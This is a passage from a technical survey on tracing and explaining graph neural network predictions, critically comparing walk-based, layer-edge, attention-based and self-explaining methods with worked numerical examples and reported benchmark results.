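After the random removals, FlowX has a second stage, in which it learns a vector of weights that determines how a walk's sampled contributions combine into one score. At each of 500 steps, it adds up the walk scores for each layer edge, normalises the totals and uses them to draw a random mask over the layer edges. It then runs the network with that mask and adjusts the weights.

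This training has two versions. To find necessary walks, one removes the selected layer edges and is trained to lower the probability of the original class. To find sufficient walks, the other keeps only the selected layer edges and is trained to preserve that probability. Both penalise masks that select more or less than a chosen fraction of the layer edges. Gui and colleagues added this penalty because simpler training often made the scores worse than they were after sampling.

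Training changes what the scores mean. Before training, the sampled scores add up to the difference between the output with all the layer edges and the output with none. The training objective doesn't preserve that total, and the trained scores can rank the same walks differently. In the example with a threshold of 1.5 for the positive class, any one of BAA, BBA, and DBA is enough for a positive prediction, but none is necessary.

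### How well FlowX did

Gui and colleagues tested FlowX on GCNs and GINs with nine datasets, including molecules, sentences and synthetic graphs. Sampling alone did better than most of the ten competing methods on Fidelity+, and training for necessity improved the results further. Training for sufficiency gave the best Fidelity- on nearly all the datasets, but RC-Explainer did better on a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. RC-Explainer starts from an empty graph and builds up a subgraph step by step, so it easily finds small explanations, and one or two words are often enough to reveal a sentence's sentiment.

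This test provides limited evidence about walks, for two reasons. First, to compare methods, Gui and colleagues converted every explanation into edge scores, adding up the scores of all the walks through an edge. The results therefore show that FlowX ranks edges well, but not whether it scores individual walks correctly. Second, each version of the training optimises almost the same quantity as the measure on which it did best.

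FlowX took 4.5 seconds per molecule on average, including training, compared with 6.0 for GNN-LRP and 0.35 for GNNExplainer. SubgraphX, which searches for a subgraph and scores it with Shapley values, took 408 seconds. These averages come from 40 molecules, whose small graphs keep the number of walks manageable. Memory can also limit FlowX on larger graphs or with more layers, because it has to store scores for every walk.

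### A test with known flows

Gui and colleagues built BA-Traffic, a set of 2,000 synthetic road maps, to test the walks themselves. Each map has 20 intersections joined by 19 roads, and the intersection with the most roads is congested. Three flows cross it, either two car flows and one bike flow or the reverse, and node features indicate each flow's type. The network has to predict which type is more common, and both the GCN and the GIN were always right on the test maps.

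A good explanation should rank the three true flows near the top. Gui and colleagues counted down the ranking until all three were included, divided that count by the total number of walks, and subtracted the result from 1. For methods that score edges, they did the same with the edges that the true flows cross. The walk-based methods scored higher.

But the measure favours walks, because there are many more walks than edges. A three-layer network on such a map has at least 488 walks, counting self-loops. A perfect ranking of walks would need only three of these and would score above 99%. If the true flows crossed six of the 38 directed edges, a perfect ranking of edges would score only 84%. So the higher scores for walk-based methods are not evidence that their rankings are more accurate.

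Unlike a walk, however, a list of edges doesn't show which edge leads to which. If cars arrive on road 1 and leave on road 3, while bikes arrive on road 2 and leave on road 4, a list of the four roads doesn't show which arrivals go with which departures. The trained networks may not have used that information, since a network might get the right answer by counting car and bike features at the intersections, without following any flow from one road to the next.

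### Flow masks against edge masks

Gui and colleagues also compared FlowMask with GNNExplainer, which has the same training objective but learns one weight per edge instead of one score per walk. With GINs, FlowMask clearly did better on seven of the nine datasets for necessity and on six for sufficiency. Most of the other comparisons were close, but FlowMask did worse for sufficiency on BACE, a set of molecules.

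Gui and colleagues conclude that finer units give better explanations. However, FlowMask adds up its walk scores into a mask over layer edges before it runs the network, while GNNExplainer must use the same weight for an edge in every layer. Some or all of the improvement could come from separate weights for each layer. FlowMask also draws its masks at random, whereas GNNExplainer uses fractional weights. A fairer test of whether scoring walks helps would compare FlowMask with a version that learns one score per layer edge but is otherwise trained the same way.

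### Edges, layer edges or walks?

Edges are the easiest units to interpret, and they can also be players in a Shapley game, as in *GNNShap* (2024). According to *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026), GNNShap first discards edges whose messages can't reach the target node. It then samples groups of the remaining edges, choosing each group size equally often, and uses weights to correct for this. The scores add up to the difference between the predicted probability with all the edges and with none. Some edges get negative scores, and in the original GNNShap tests on Cora, dropping them raised the probability of the predicted class.

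Gui and colleagues left edge-based Shapley methods out of their comparison, arguing that an edge's Shapley value can equal the sum of the values of the walks through it. But in the running example, A–B has a Shapley value of 7.5, while the values of the walks through it add up to 10. An edge-based Shapley method would have been a useful addition to the comparison.

Edge scores also can't show where in the network an error arose. The *WSDM26 GNN XAI Tutorial* calls for "layer-wise provenance", a record of how inputs change from layer to layer, so that data scientists can locate errors. Both layer edges and walks contain this kind of information.

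In *Explanations of GNN on Evolving Graphs via Axiomatic Layer Edges*, Liu and Xie (2025) want to explain why a prediction changes when a graph's edge weights change, for example as a rumour spreads and users interact more often. They prefer layer edges as a compromise between walks and edges. In their view, walks describe the computation most faithfully but are too hard to read, while edges are easy to read but lose too much.

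Walks also can't always be changed independently, because they can share a layer edge. Suppose the weight of B → A drops from 1 to 0.5, and an explanation includes DBA but not BBA. To test it, we would apply the new weight to DBA and the old one to BBA. But both walks use B → A in layer 2, and each layer edge has only one weight. If the explanation consisted of layer edges instead, we could test it by changing those edges and running the network.

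The first of the three steps in Liu and Xie's method divides the change in the model's output among the walks, using DeepLIFT, a method that attributes the difference between two runs of a network to the differences in their inputs. The second step uses Shapley values to divide each walk's share among the layer edges on it that changed. Suppose the weight of D → B in layer 1 falls from 1 to 0.9 and the weight of B → A in layer 2 falls from 1 to 0.5. The value of DBA falls from 5 to 5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 2.25, a change of −2.75. The Shapley values are −0.375 for D → B and −2.375 for B → A, which reflects how much each weight changed better than an equal split of −1.375 each.

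This improvement matters only for changes between two graphs that both contain the walk. An ordinary explanation of one prediction starts from an empty graph, where a walk contributes nothing until all its layer edges are present. Every layer edge is equally essential, so the Shapley split is the same as the equal split.

The last step chooses a small set of layer edges. Liu and Xie look for the set whose weight changes alone bring the predicted probabilities closest to those for the new graph. Taking the layer edges with the highest scores can fail because a classifier's probabilities depend on the differences between its class scores. For example, a layer edge that adds 3 to every class score has a large effect on those scores but none on the probabilities. The time needed to choose the set grows with the cube of the number of changed layer edges. On large graphs, this step and the search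 for changed walks take up much of the running time.

Liu and Xie tested this on two-layer networks for classifying nodes, predicting links and classifying graphs. On graphs that changed over time, layer edges reproduced the new prediction most accurately at almost every explanation size, with some exceptions on Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter. Layer edges also beat a version of the same method that chose whole edges. This advantage is partly built in, because explanation size is measured as a fraction of all changed edges or layer edges. Every set of whole edges therefore has an equivalent set of layer edges of the same relative size, so the best set of layer edges can't be worse than the best set of whole edges. Liu and Xie argue that layer edges are easier to understand than walks, but they didn't test this with readers.

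In another experiment, they broke a pattern in a graph by deleting one edge and slightly changed the weights of several edges elsewhere. Each method had to pick the edge that explained the change in the prediction:

| Method | Circle | House |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and Xie | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| DeepLIFT | 88.5% | 99.0% |
| GNNExplainer | 90.7% | 36.2% |
| PGExplainer | 47.7% | 60.3% |
| FlowX | 41.6% | 2.4% |
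| GNN-LRP | 11.5% | 17.6% |

FlowX's 2.4% is too low to be explained by inaccuracy alone. In the examples that Liu and Xie show, five or six edges changed, so a random choice among them would be right about 17% to 20% of the time. FlowX explains one graph at a time, so to apply it to a change between graphs, Liu and Xie subtracted the old graph's scores from the new graph's when the predicted class changed. A deleted edge scores 0 in the new graph. If it scored highly in the old one, the subtraction gives it a large negative score and puts it at the bottom of the ranking.

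DeepLIFT, which also explains the difference between two graphs, did nearly as well as Liu and Xie's method on houses. The results probably show mainly that methods for explaining single predictions adapt badly to explaining changes. The GCNs were only 75.5% accurate on circles and 84.7% on houses, so the deleted edge may not always have been what changed the prediction.

### Using layer edges to find a subgraph

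Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use layer edges in *FSX* as a first step towards node scores. They call these "message flows", but each is a single message along one edge in one layer, not a walk. FSX weakens one message at a time by multiplying it by a number below 1, and records how much the model's score for the predicted class changes. It keeps the 20% of messages with the largest effects, and the nodes and edges they use form a subgraph.

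The two-layer example has 12 messages between neighbours. If FSX multiplies them by 0, the message from B to A in layer 2 scores 8 and the message from D to B in layer 1 scores 5. These are the top 20%, rounded down to two messages, so the subgraph contains A, B and D but not C.

The second step is a Shapley-like game among the nodes of the subgraph. A group's value is the model's score for that group alone, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the total effect of the selected messages inside the group. FSX adds the nodes in 100 random orders and averages their contributions, giving more weight to groups that contain more of the selected messages. Because of this weighting, the node scores needn't add up to the prediction. If the model's score for the class is negative, as it can be before conversion to a probability, including more of the selected messages lowers a group's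 value instead of raising it.

Weakening one message at a time also misses redundant evidence. When the output is capped, as in the first section, every message can score 0, which makes the choice of subgraph arbitrary. FSX can't correct a bad choice later, because its second step considers only the nodes that the first step keeps. FlowX avoids this problem because it keeps removing layer edges until the output falls.

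This method is faster than FlowX because it runs the network far fewer times. Its first step runs the network once for every message, although Feng and colleagues describe that step as a single forward pass. For a molecule with 30 atoms and 32 bonds and a three-layer network, the first step takes 192 runs. If it keeps half the atoms, the second step takes another 1,500 runs on a smaller graph. FlowX's sampling stage would need about 14,100 runs.

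Feng and colleagues compared FSX with FlowX, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphEXT, another game-theoretic method, on three-layer GINs, using two molecule datasets and two sentence datasets. FSX had the highest Fidelity+ at every explanation size, the lowest Fidelity- on most datasets and a much shorter running time. However, they measured fidelity by removing or keeping nodes. FSX scores nodes directly, while FlowX scores walks, and converting those to node scores loses information. The results support FSX as a fast way to rank nodes, but they don't show that it finds the routes a prediction depends on.

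## Do attention weights show where the information came from?

A graph attention network (GAT) gives the messages arriving at each node positive weights that add up to 1, and these weights seem to explain its predictions. For example, a weight of 0.8 on one of a paper's citations in Cora seems to show that this citation largely determined the paper's predicted subject. Veličković and colleagues say the scores behind these weights indicate how important one node's features are to another, and suggest that studying the weights could make the model easier to interpret.

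Researchers have argued about this since 2019, mostly about language models. As *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) recounts, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often don't correlate with gradient-based scores, and that different weights can lead to the same prediction. In a GNN, for example, if a node's two incoming messages are both 2, their weighted sum is 2 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on how one tests the weights. For GNNs, *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) describes a consensus that attention weights are unreliable as attributions.

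### Combining the weights from several layers

A network with several layers has several attention weights for each edge. When Luo and colleagues compared PGExplainer with attention, they averaged each edge's weights over the layers of a separately trained attention network. By default, PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.attention_explainer* takes an edge's largest weight over all layers and heads, where a head is one of several sets of attention weights that a layer computes in parallel.

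Neither approach accounts for what happens to a message after it arrives. In the running example, with edges A–B, A–C and B–D, suppose that D → B has a weight of 0.9 in both layers of a GAT and B → A has a weight of 0.1 in layer 2. D's message then reaches A with a total weight of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The layer 2 weight of D → B has no effect on A, but the average of the two D → B weights is still 0.9.

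An edge can also appear several times in the computation tree. GAtt, a method by Shin and colleagues, accounts for both problems. It multiplies the edge's weight at each appearance by all the later weights on the path to the target, then adds up the products.

In the example given for GAtt, the edge from node 40 to node 27 appears twice in node 27's tree in a two-layer GAT. In layer 2, the edge leads straight to the target and has a weight of 0.25. In layer 1, it has a weight of 0.9, but the information must then pass through node 27's self-loop, which has a weight of 0.25. GAtt therefore scores the edge 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475, while a plain average gives 0.575. If an edge one hop further out had a weight of 0.9 in both layers, averaging would rank it first. GAtt would score it only 0.225 if the next edge toward node 27 had a weight of 0.25.

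To write this for any number of layers, let $P^{(t)}_{wu}$ be the attention weight on the message from $u$ to $w$ in layer $t$. For a network with $T$ layers, the score of the edge from $u$ to $w$ for target $v$ is

$$\phi_v(u \to w) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[P^{(T)} P^{(T-1)} \cdots P^{(t+1)}\right]_{vw} P^{(t)}_{wu}.$$

The matrix product adds up all the routes from $w$ to $v$ through the later layers, each weighted by the attention along it. No layers follow the last one, so its product is the identity matrix and only edges into $v$ count. Each row of an attention matrix adds up to 1, and so does each row of a product of such matrices. The scores for each layer, including self-loops, therefore add up to 1, and the scores for the whole network add up to $T$, whatever the output is. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues,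 2025) also combines attention matrices over layers and heads, for networks in which every node can receive messages from every other.

GAtt needs no training and no extra runs of the network. For 10,000 nodes of Arxiv, a large citation network, GAtt took about 15 minutes, plain gradients took four minutes, and PGExplainer took almost 15 hours.

### How well GAtt predicts the effect of an edge

Shin and colleagues tested GAtt on seven datasets of citations and web pages. They picked 100 target nodes in each, weakened one edge at a time, and checked whether edges with higher scores caused larger drops in the probability of the predicted class. They also measured how well the scores identified the edges that changed the predicted class, using the AUC, which is about 0.5 for random scores. These are the results for two-layer networks on Cora, where GATv2 is a later version of GAT:

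| Measure | Model | GAtt | Average over layers | Random scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with the drop in probability | GAT | 0.85 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| | GATv2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| AUC for changes of class | GAT | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| | GATv2 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Multiplying by the later weights matters most in deeper networks. Without that step, the correlation for a three-layer GAT on PubMed, another citation network, fell from 0.85 to 0.42. GAtt was also less accurate with more heads. When the same kind of network had eight heads instead of one, and the weights were averaged over the heads, the correlation was 0.60.

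The way Shin and colleagues weakened the edges probably inflates the correlations. They set an edge's score to 0 before the network turned the scores into weights. They didn't delete the edge, because that could give the network an unusual input, or set its final weight to 0, because the remaining weights would no longer add up to 1. But the weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and $\exp(0)$ is 1. If three messages have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first has a weight of 0.79, and setting its score to 0 still leaves it with 0.33. If its score were −1, the same step would raise its weight from 0.16 to 0.33.

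The test also changes some edges much more than others. A small change in a score changes the weight $\alpha$ by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ times as much, which is 0.25 times for a weight of 0.5 and about 0.01 times for a weight of 0.01. *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses this factor to explain why edge masks are hard to learn in attention-based networks. In Shin and colleagues' test, edges with very low weights hardly change, so they can't have much effect on the output. This alone produces some correlation between attention and effect. Averaging benefits from this too, but it still did far worse than GAtt.

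A high correlation can also depend on a few edges with large effects. For a two-layer GAT on Arxiv, the ordinary correlation was 0.78, but the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the edges, was 0.26.

### Why GATv2 is harder to explain

The two models differ in how they score a neighbour. Brody, Alon and Yahav introduced GATv2 after noticing a limitation of the original, which they describe in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (2021). If we split GAT's learned vector $q$ into $q_1$ and $q_2$, the two scores are

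$$s^{\mathrm{GAT}}_{vw} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(q_1^{\top} W h_v + q_2^{\top} W h_w\right), \qquad s^{\mathrm{GATv2}}_{vw} = q^{\top}\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(W (h_v \,\Vert\, h_w)\right).$$

In a GAT, the receiving node $v$ adds the same number to every neighbour's score. LeakyReLU preserves order, so the neighbours' ranking depends only on $q_2^{\top} W h_w$. If B outranks C for one node, B outranks C for every node that has both as neighbours. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

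The receiving node can only change how strongly the weights favour the higher-ranked neighbours. Suppose B and C contribute 3 and 1 to their scores. If the receiving node adds 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If it adds −4, both totals are negative, LeakyReLU shrinks them to a fifth of their size, and the weights become 0.60 and 0.40. A high weight in a GAT may therefore mean only that the neighbour ranks highly whichever node is receiving.

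GATv2 can rank neighbours differently for each receiving node. Brody and colleagues tested this with a task in which each node had to find the neighbour with a matching letter and copy its number. A GAT with one head couldn't learn the training examples, while GATv2 was always right, even with 100 letters.

According to Shin and colleagues, GAtt does better on GAT because a fixed ranking makes the weights' relation to the output more predictable. If so, GAtt works best on the less capable kind of attention. GAtt also did badly on SuperGAT, another attention-based network, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.17 for two versions on Cora. The test may also contribute to the gap, since the effect of setting a score to 0 depends on the size of the model's scores.

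They also used the Infection benchmark, where a network predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected node and the correct explanation is the path between them. These are the AUCs for picking out the path's edges in three-layer networks:

| Method | GAT | GATv2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAtt | 0.998 | 0.863 |
| Average over layers | 0.879 | 0.472 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.947 | 0.785 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.927 | 0.761 |
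| PGExplainer | 0.717 | 0.818 |

GATv2 was more accurate than GAT on the task (99.9% compared with 92.7%), yet GAtt explained GATv2's predictions less well. Six of the seven methods that don't use attention weights also did worse on GATv2, so the problem isn't limited to attention. The network may use more than the correct path. To predict that the nearest infected node is three hops away, it also has to rule out closer infected nodes, using information that travels along other edges.

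Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based GNNs are "indeed highly explainable", but the evidence supports this much better for GAT than for such networks in general. For GATv2, they point to the high AUCs for changes in the predicted class, which they consider the most important measure in practice. But those changes seem to have been rare. On PubMed, random scores had an AUC of 0.13 for a two-layer GATv2, which is very unlikely unless only a few edges changed a prediction. GAtt's AUC of 0.997 there probably depends on the same few edges.

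### A weight is not a contribution

Even a correctly combined attention weight leaves out what the message contains. The network multiplies the weight by the transformed vector $W h_w$, so a large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing. Suppose A receives messages from B and C, and the model computes a class score by multiplying A's two numbers by 4 and −3 and adding the results:

| Neighbour | Attention weight | Transformed vector | Length after weighting | Contribution to class score |
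| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.1 | (3, 4) | 0.50 | 0 |

B has nine times C's weight, but C's weighted message is more than five times as long as B's. C still contributes nothing to this class, because the two terms cancel: 0.1 × (4×3 − 3×4) = 0. For another class, C's contribution could be large or negative. An attention weight is always positive and is the same for every class, so it can't show any of this.

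Large weights on short vectors do occur in practice. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) examined BERT, a language model that also uses attention. Earlier work had found that BERT puts very large weights on the marker that separates two passages. But when Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the transformed vector, the marker's contribution was small. Its weight and its vector's length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so they largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. One explanation is that the weights must add up to 1, so the model has to give weight to some input even when none is useful. GATs have the same constraint, so the same could happen there.

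GAtt has this problem too. The averaging network from the section on influence is in effect a GAT with equal weights for all of a node's messages. Its node features are A = 1, B = 2, C = 0 and D = 5. GAtt gives C → A a score of 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.44 and D → B a score of 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11. But C → A contributes only 0.17 to A's output of 1.39, while D → B contributes 0.56. In this network, the product of the weights along a walk is the derivative of the output with respect to the walk's input, so we have to multiply it by that input to get the walk's contribution.

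Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) accounts for the content of messages because it divides a score according to what each message adds. *DEGREE* (2023) applied a related decomposition to GATs as well as GCNs and used layer-averaged attention as a baseline. More recent work has focused on transformers, which include BERT. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that LRP needs an extra rule in transformers for the product of an attention weight and a transformed vector.

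A rule for tracing a prediction back through attention must specify whether to trace the weights too. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes methods that hold the weights fixed and trace only the transformed vectors, and another, AttnLRP, that also traces how the network computed the weights. Suppose B sends 2 with a weight of 0.88 and C sends 0 with a weight of 0.12, so the output is 1.76. Methods that hold the weights fixed credit B with the whole 1.76 and C with 0. But without C, B's weight would be 1 and the output would be 2. C lowered the output by reducing B's weight, and only a method that traces the weights can account for this.

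### When attention does track importance

Attention weights can still help identify which nodes matter. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) used a GAT to predict a photograph's composition from its regions. Removing the regions with the highest attention weights first lowered the model's confidence faster than removing regions at random, and removing those with the lowest weights first had little effect until most were gone. These results are averages over many photographs, so they don't show that the weights are right for any particular one.

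Training can also make attention more faithful. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) compared attention with GNNExplainer and GraphMask on networks that coordinate teams of agents. GNNExplainer was the most faithful of the three for ordinary networks, but attention became the most faithful when training also pushed each network to concentrate its attention on few neighbours.

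Some networks also use attention to weigh whole types of connection, called meta-paths, such as "films with the same director". In *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?*, Jiang, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a network called HAN 100 times on each of three datasets. They checked whether a meta-path's gradient-based score was higher in the runs where its attention weight was higher. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.70 on IMDB, a film dataset, and 0.44 on ACM, but only 0.05 on DBLP, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gradient passes through the attention weight and is multiplied by it, which should produce some correlation, so the lack of one on DBLP is striking.

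HAN also uses attention on individual edges, which may compensate for a low weight on a meta-path. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the edge-level attention with GCN layers, the correlation rose to 0.60 on DBLP and to 0.86 on IMDB, the highest of all. On IMDB, the network put nearly all its weight on one meta-path. Yet forcing it to weight both equally improved its predictions, so the other meta-path also contained useful information.

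## Which architectures make tracing easier or harder?

In a plain message-passing network, every walk takes one step per layer, either along an edge in the data or along a self-loop. Many newer designs change this to carry information further or to make deep networks work better. The table shows what five of them do to the running example, which has edges A–B, A–C and B–D, features A = 1, B = 2, C = 0 and D = 5, and two layers that add up messages.

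| Design | What changes | Routes to A | Output at A | Share from D's input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | – | 8 | 12 | 42% |
| Residual connections | Each layer adds a node's old value to its new one | 15 | 19 | 26% |
| Jumping connections | The output adds A's input and its values after both layers | 12 | 16 | 31% |
| Rewiring | An extra edge joins A and D | 12 | 25 | 60% |
| Virtual node | An extra node, starting at 0, is a neighbour of every node | 16 | 20 | 50% |
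| All-pairs messages | Every node is a neighbour of every other | 16 | 32 | 63% |

### Residual and jumping connections

Lee (2025) explains in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that residual connections reinforce a node's own information after each round of mixing, so its embedding takes longer to become similar to those of the other nodes.

Nearby nodes gain more routes than distant ones. A's input now has six routes to A's output instead of three, and B's has four instead of two, but D's still has only one, because D's message needs both layers to reach A. The three extra routes from A's input don't use an edge, so deleting or masking edges can't block them. With all three edges deleted, A's output is still 4, compared with 1 in the plain network. Walk-based methods also have to treat the residual connection and the self-loop as different steps, because a layer's weights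 apply only to the self-loop.

Jumping connections, which Xu and colleagues introduced in their jumping knowledge networks, let the prediction use a node's embeddings from several layers. If the network sums these embeddings, tracing becomes slightly easier. A's output of 16 is then 1 + 3 + 12, where the 1 is A's own input, the 3 comes from at most one hop away, and only the 12 can contain anything from D. If the network takes the largest value instead, the output is 12 and the gradient passes only through the last layer, even if another layer's value was almost as large.

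### Rewired graphs

Rewiring changes the graph on which the network passes messages, usually to reduce over-squashing. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (Attali, Pernelle and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any rule that adds or removes edges, and possibly adds nodes. Some methods rewire the graph once before training, while others keep changing it as the network learns.

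In the graph with the extra edge between A and D, deleting that edge lowers A's output by 13, while deleting A–B lowers it by only 10. The most important edge in the explanation therefore doesn't exist in the data. In a molecule, it would be a bond between two atoms that aren't bonded. Scores for node features are easier to interpret, because the value 5 comes from D whichever path it takes.

We also have to decide whether to delete edges from the original graph or the rewired one. Suppose the rule added A–D because A and D are two hops apart. Deleting B–D from the rewired graph lowers the output from 25 to 18. But if we delete B–D from the original graph and apply the rule again, A–D disappears too, and the output falls to 7. The first test measures only the effect of the messages sent along B–D, while the second also includes that edge's effect on the rewiring.

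Some rewiring rules depend on properties of the whole graph, such as effective resistance, so deleting one edge can change which edges appear far away. Others use the node features. Delaunay rewiring, for example, discards the original edges and connects nodes according to where their features place them in a two-dimensional space. A feature can then affect a prediction by changing a node's neighbours, and a gradient computed on the rewired graph doesn't measure that effect. Attali and colleagues warn that using features in rewiring makes it harder to tell whether better accuracy comes from the new connections.

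### Virtual nodes and global attention

With a virtual node, no two nodes are more than two hops apart. After two layers, each node's receptive field includes the whole graph, so we can no longer use it to rule out any inputs.

In the example, the virtual node V adds up 1 + 2 + 0 + 5 = 8 in layer 1 and sends that 8 to A in layer 2. The message from V to A is as large as the one from B to A, so an edge-based explanation would rank them equally. But a high score for V → A shows only that something in the graph mattered. We also have to trace V's incoming messages to find out that 5 of the 8 came from D.

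This is simple as long as V only adds. Suppose V instead subtracts 6 from its total and applies ReLU, so that it sends 2. Blocking either B's or D's message to V reduces this to 0, although B sent 2 and D sent 5. B and D each have a Shapley value of 5/6, and A has 1/3. Any node with several neighbours can combine messages this way, but a virtual node does it for the entire graph, so each node's contribution may depend on every other node.

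Global attention lets every node receive messages directly from every other, with learned weights that Lee calls a "soft topology". D's message can reach A in one step without passing through B or V, so we can identify D as the source by tracing a single layer. Tracing through more layers is harder because there are many more walks to follow. In a molecule with 30 atoms and 32 bonds, about 30 three-step walks end at a typical atom if messages follow the bonds and self-loops, compared with 27,000 under global attention. Lee also points out that softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, never gives a weight of exactly zero, so we can't exclude any node without looking at the weights and the data.

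### Positional encodings

If every node receives messages from every other node, the messages no longer show which nodes share an edge in the data. Many such networks therefore add positional encodings, extra node features that are computed before the network runs and describe a node's place in the graph. A trace that ends at the input features treats an encoding as the node's own data, although the encoding may depend on edges far away.

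For example, suppose each node's encoding is the probability that a random walker starting there is back after two steps. This time the walker moves to a neighbour at every step. From A, it goes to B half the time, and from B it returns to A with probability 1/2. The other half of the time it goes to C and always returns. A's encoding is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. If we delete the edge B–D, the walker always returns from B too, and A's encoding rises to 1.

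Suppose a network's prediction for A is just A's encoding. The prediction depends on the edge B–D, which doesn't touch A, but gradient times input attributes the whole 0.75 to A and nothing to any edge. An edge mask could also block every message without changing the prediction, so the empty subgraph would look like a perfect explanation.

We can trace the prediction to its source by recomputing the encodings each time we delete an edge, or by treating their calculation as an extra first layer and tracing through that too. Recomputing the encodings gives B–D a score of −0.25. Encodings based on longer walks or on the eigenvectors of a matrix for the whole graph can depend on many more edges. Attali and colleagues list it as an open problem to determine when features that carry distant information make rewiring unnecessary.

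### Networks that choose their own explanations

Some networks are built to make tracing unnecessary. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason for wanting them in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*. They consider ordinary GNNs that never lose information when they combine messages. They prove that the only explanation of a single node's prediction that contains everything affecting it and nothing else is the node's whole receptive field, whatever the network has learned.

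A self-explaining GNN is designed to avoid this. A detector selects a subgraph, and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph alone. If this works as intended, the subgraph is the explanation, and nothing outside it can affect the prediction.

One of the best-known designs is Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Like PGExplainer, it scores each edge with a small network that reads the embeddings of the edge's two nodes. As *i-WiViG* (2025) describes it, the score is a probability $\alpha_{uv}$, which then serves as the edge's weight when the GNN makes its prediction. Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty for each edge,

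$$\beta \left[\alpha_{uv} \log \frac{\alpha_{uv}}{r} + (1-\alpha_{uv}) \log \frac{1-\alpha_{uv}}{1-r}\right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $r$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses.

The penalty is zero when $\alpha_{uv} = r$. If $r$ is 0.7, raising an edge's probability to 1 gives a penalty of $0.36\beta$, and lowering it to 0.1 gives a penalty of $0.79\beta$. An edge that makes no difference to the classification therefore ends up near 0.7, not near 0, so a value of 0.7 doesn't mean that the edge is fairly important.

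### How information leaks into the selected subgraph

The detector is usually a GNN itself and computes its scores from embeddings that already contain information from the neighbourhood. Its choice of edges can therefore carry information about nodes that aren't in the explanation.

Suppose the detector runs the two layers of the example on the full graph and selects A–B if A's embedding is above 10, and A–C otherwise. With D = 5, A's embedding is 12, so the detector selects A–B as the explanation. With D = 0, the embedding is 7, so it selects A–C. The classifier can learn to predict "positive" from A–B and "negative" from A–C. D's feature then determines the prediction, even though D appears in neither explanation.

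In *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) prove that such a code can be an optimal solution for GSAT and four other designs. In their example, each graph has red and blue nodes connected at random, plus one green and one violet node with no edges. The task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The detector can count the red and blue nodes and select the violet node if there are more blue ones, or the green node otherwise, so the classifier only has to read the selected node's colour.

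The green and violet nodes are in every graph, so they can't be evidence for either answer. But the predictions are always right, and a one-node explanation is about as small as possible, so neither the classification error nor a penalty on explanation size discourages the code.

Networks also learned codes like this without encouragement. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues trained several designs in the usual way, with settings that favoured short explanations. They then added parts of the original graph back to each explanation and rejected the explanation if the predicted class ever changed. The SMGNN design penalises the size of the selected subgraph.

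| Data | Network | Accuracy | Explanations rejected | What the explanations highlighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes |
| Handwritten digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| Handwritten digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Words that express emotion |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole graph |

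The same design can give meaningless explanations on one dataset and sensible ones on another, and high accuracy doesn't show which has happened. A rejection rate of zero doesn't either, because GSAT scored zero on the sentences by selecting everything, which left nothing to add back. The test can also reject a faithful explanation if the partial graphs are too unlike the training data, so the rates don't exactly measure how many explanations are bad. But that is unlikely to account for a rejection rate of 99.5% on explanations that consist of background pixels.

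These results fit the earlier conclusion of *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) that one can't assume these networks are faithful by design, and that results depend heavily on the dataset.

### Feeding explanations back into message passing

EXPASS, from Giunchiglia, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Training GNNs using Explanation Directed Message Passing*, uses explanations to train an ordinary GNN. After an initial period of normal training, it runs an explanation method such as GNNExplainer on a sample of the graphs that the network classifies correctly. It then multiplies each message by its edge's explanation score $s_{uv}$:

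$$h_u^{(t+1)} = U_t\Big(h_u^{(t)},\; \sum_{v \in N(u)} s_{uv}\, M_t\big(h_u^{(t)}, h_v^{(t)}\big)\Big).$$

EXPASS's scores come from the full network, so they bring information from several hops away into every layer. This makes tracing harder, though Giunchiglia and colleagues present it as an advantage. In the example, A's value after layer 1 normally can't depend on D, but with EXPASS it can, because D's feature may affect the score of the edge from B to A. A trace that holds the scores fixed would miss this dependence.

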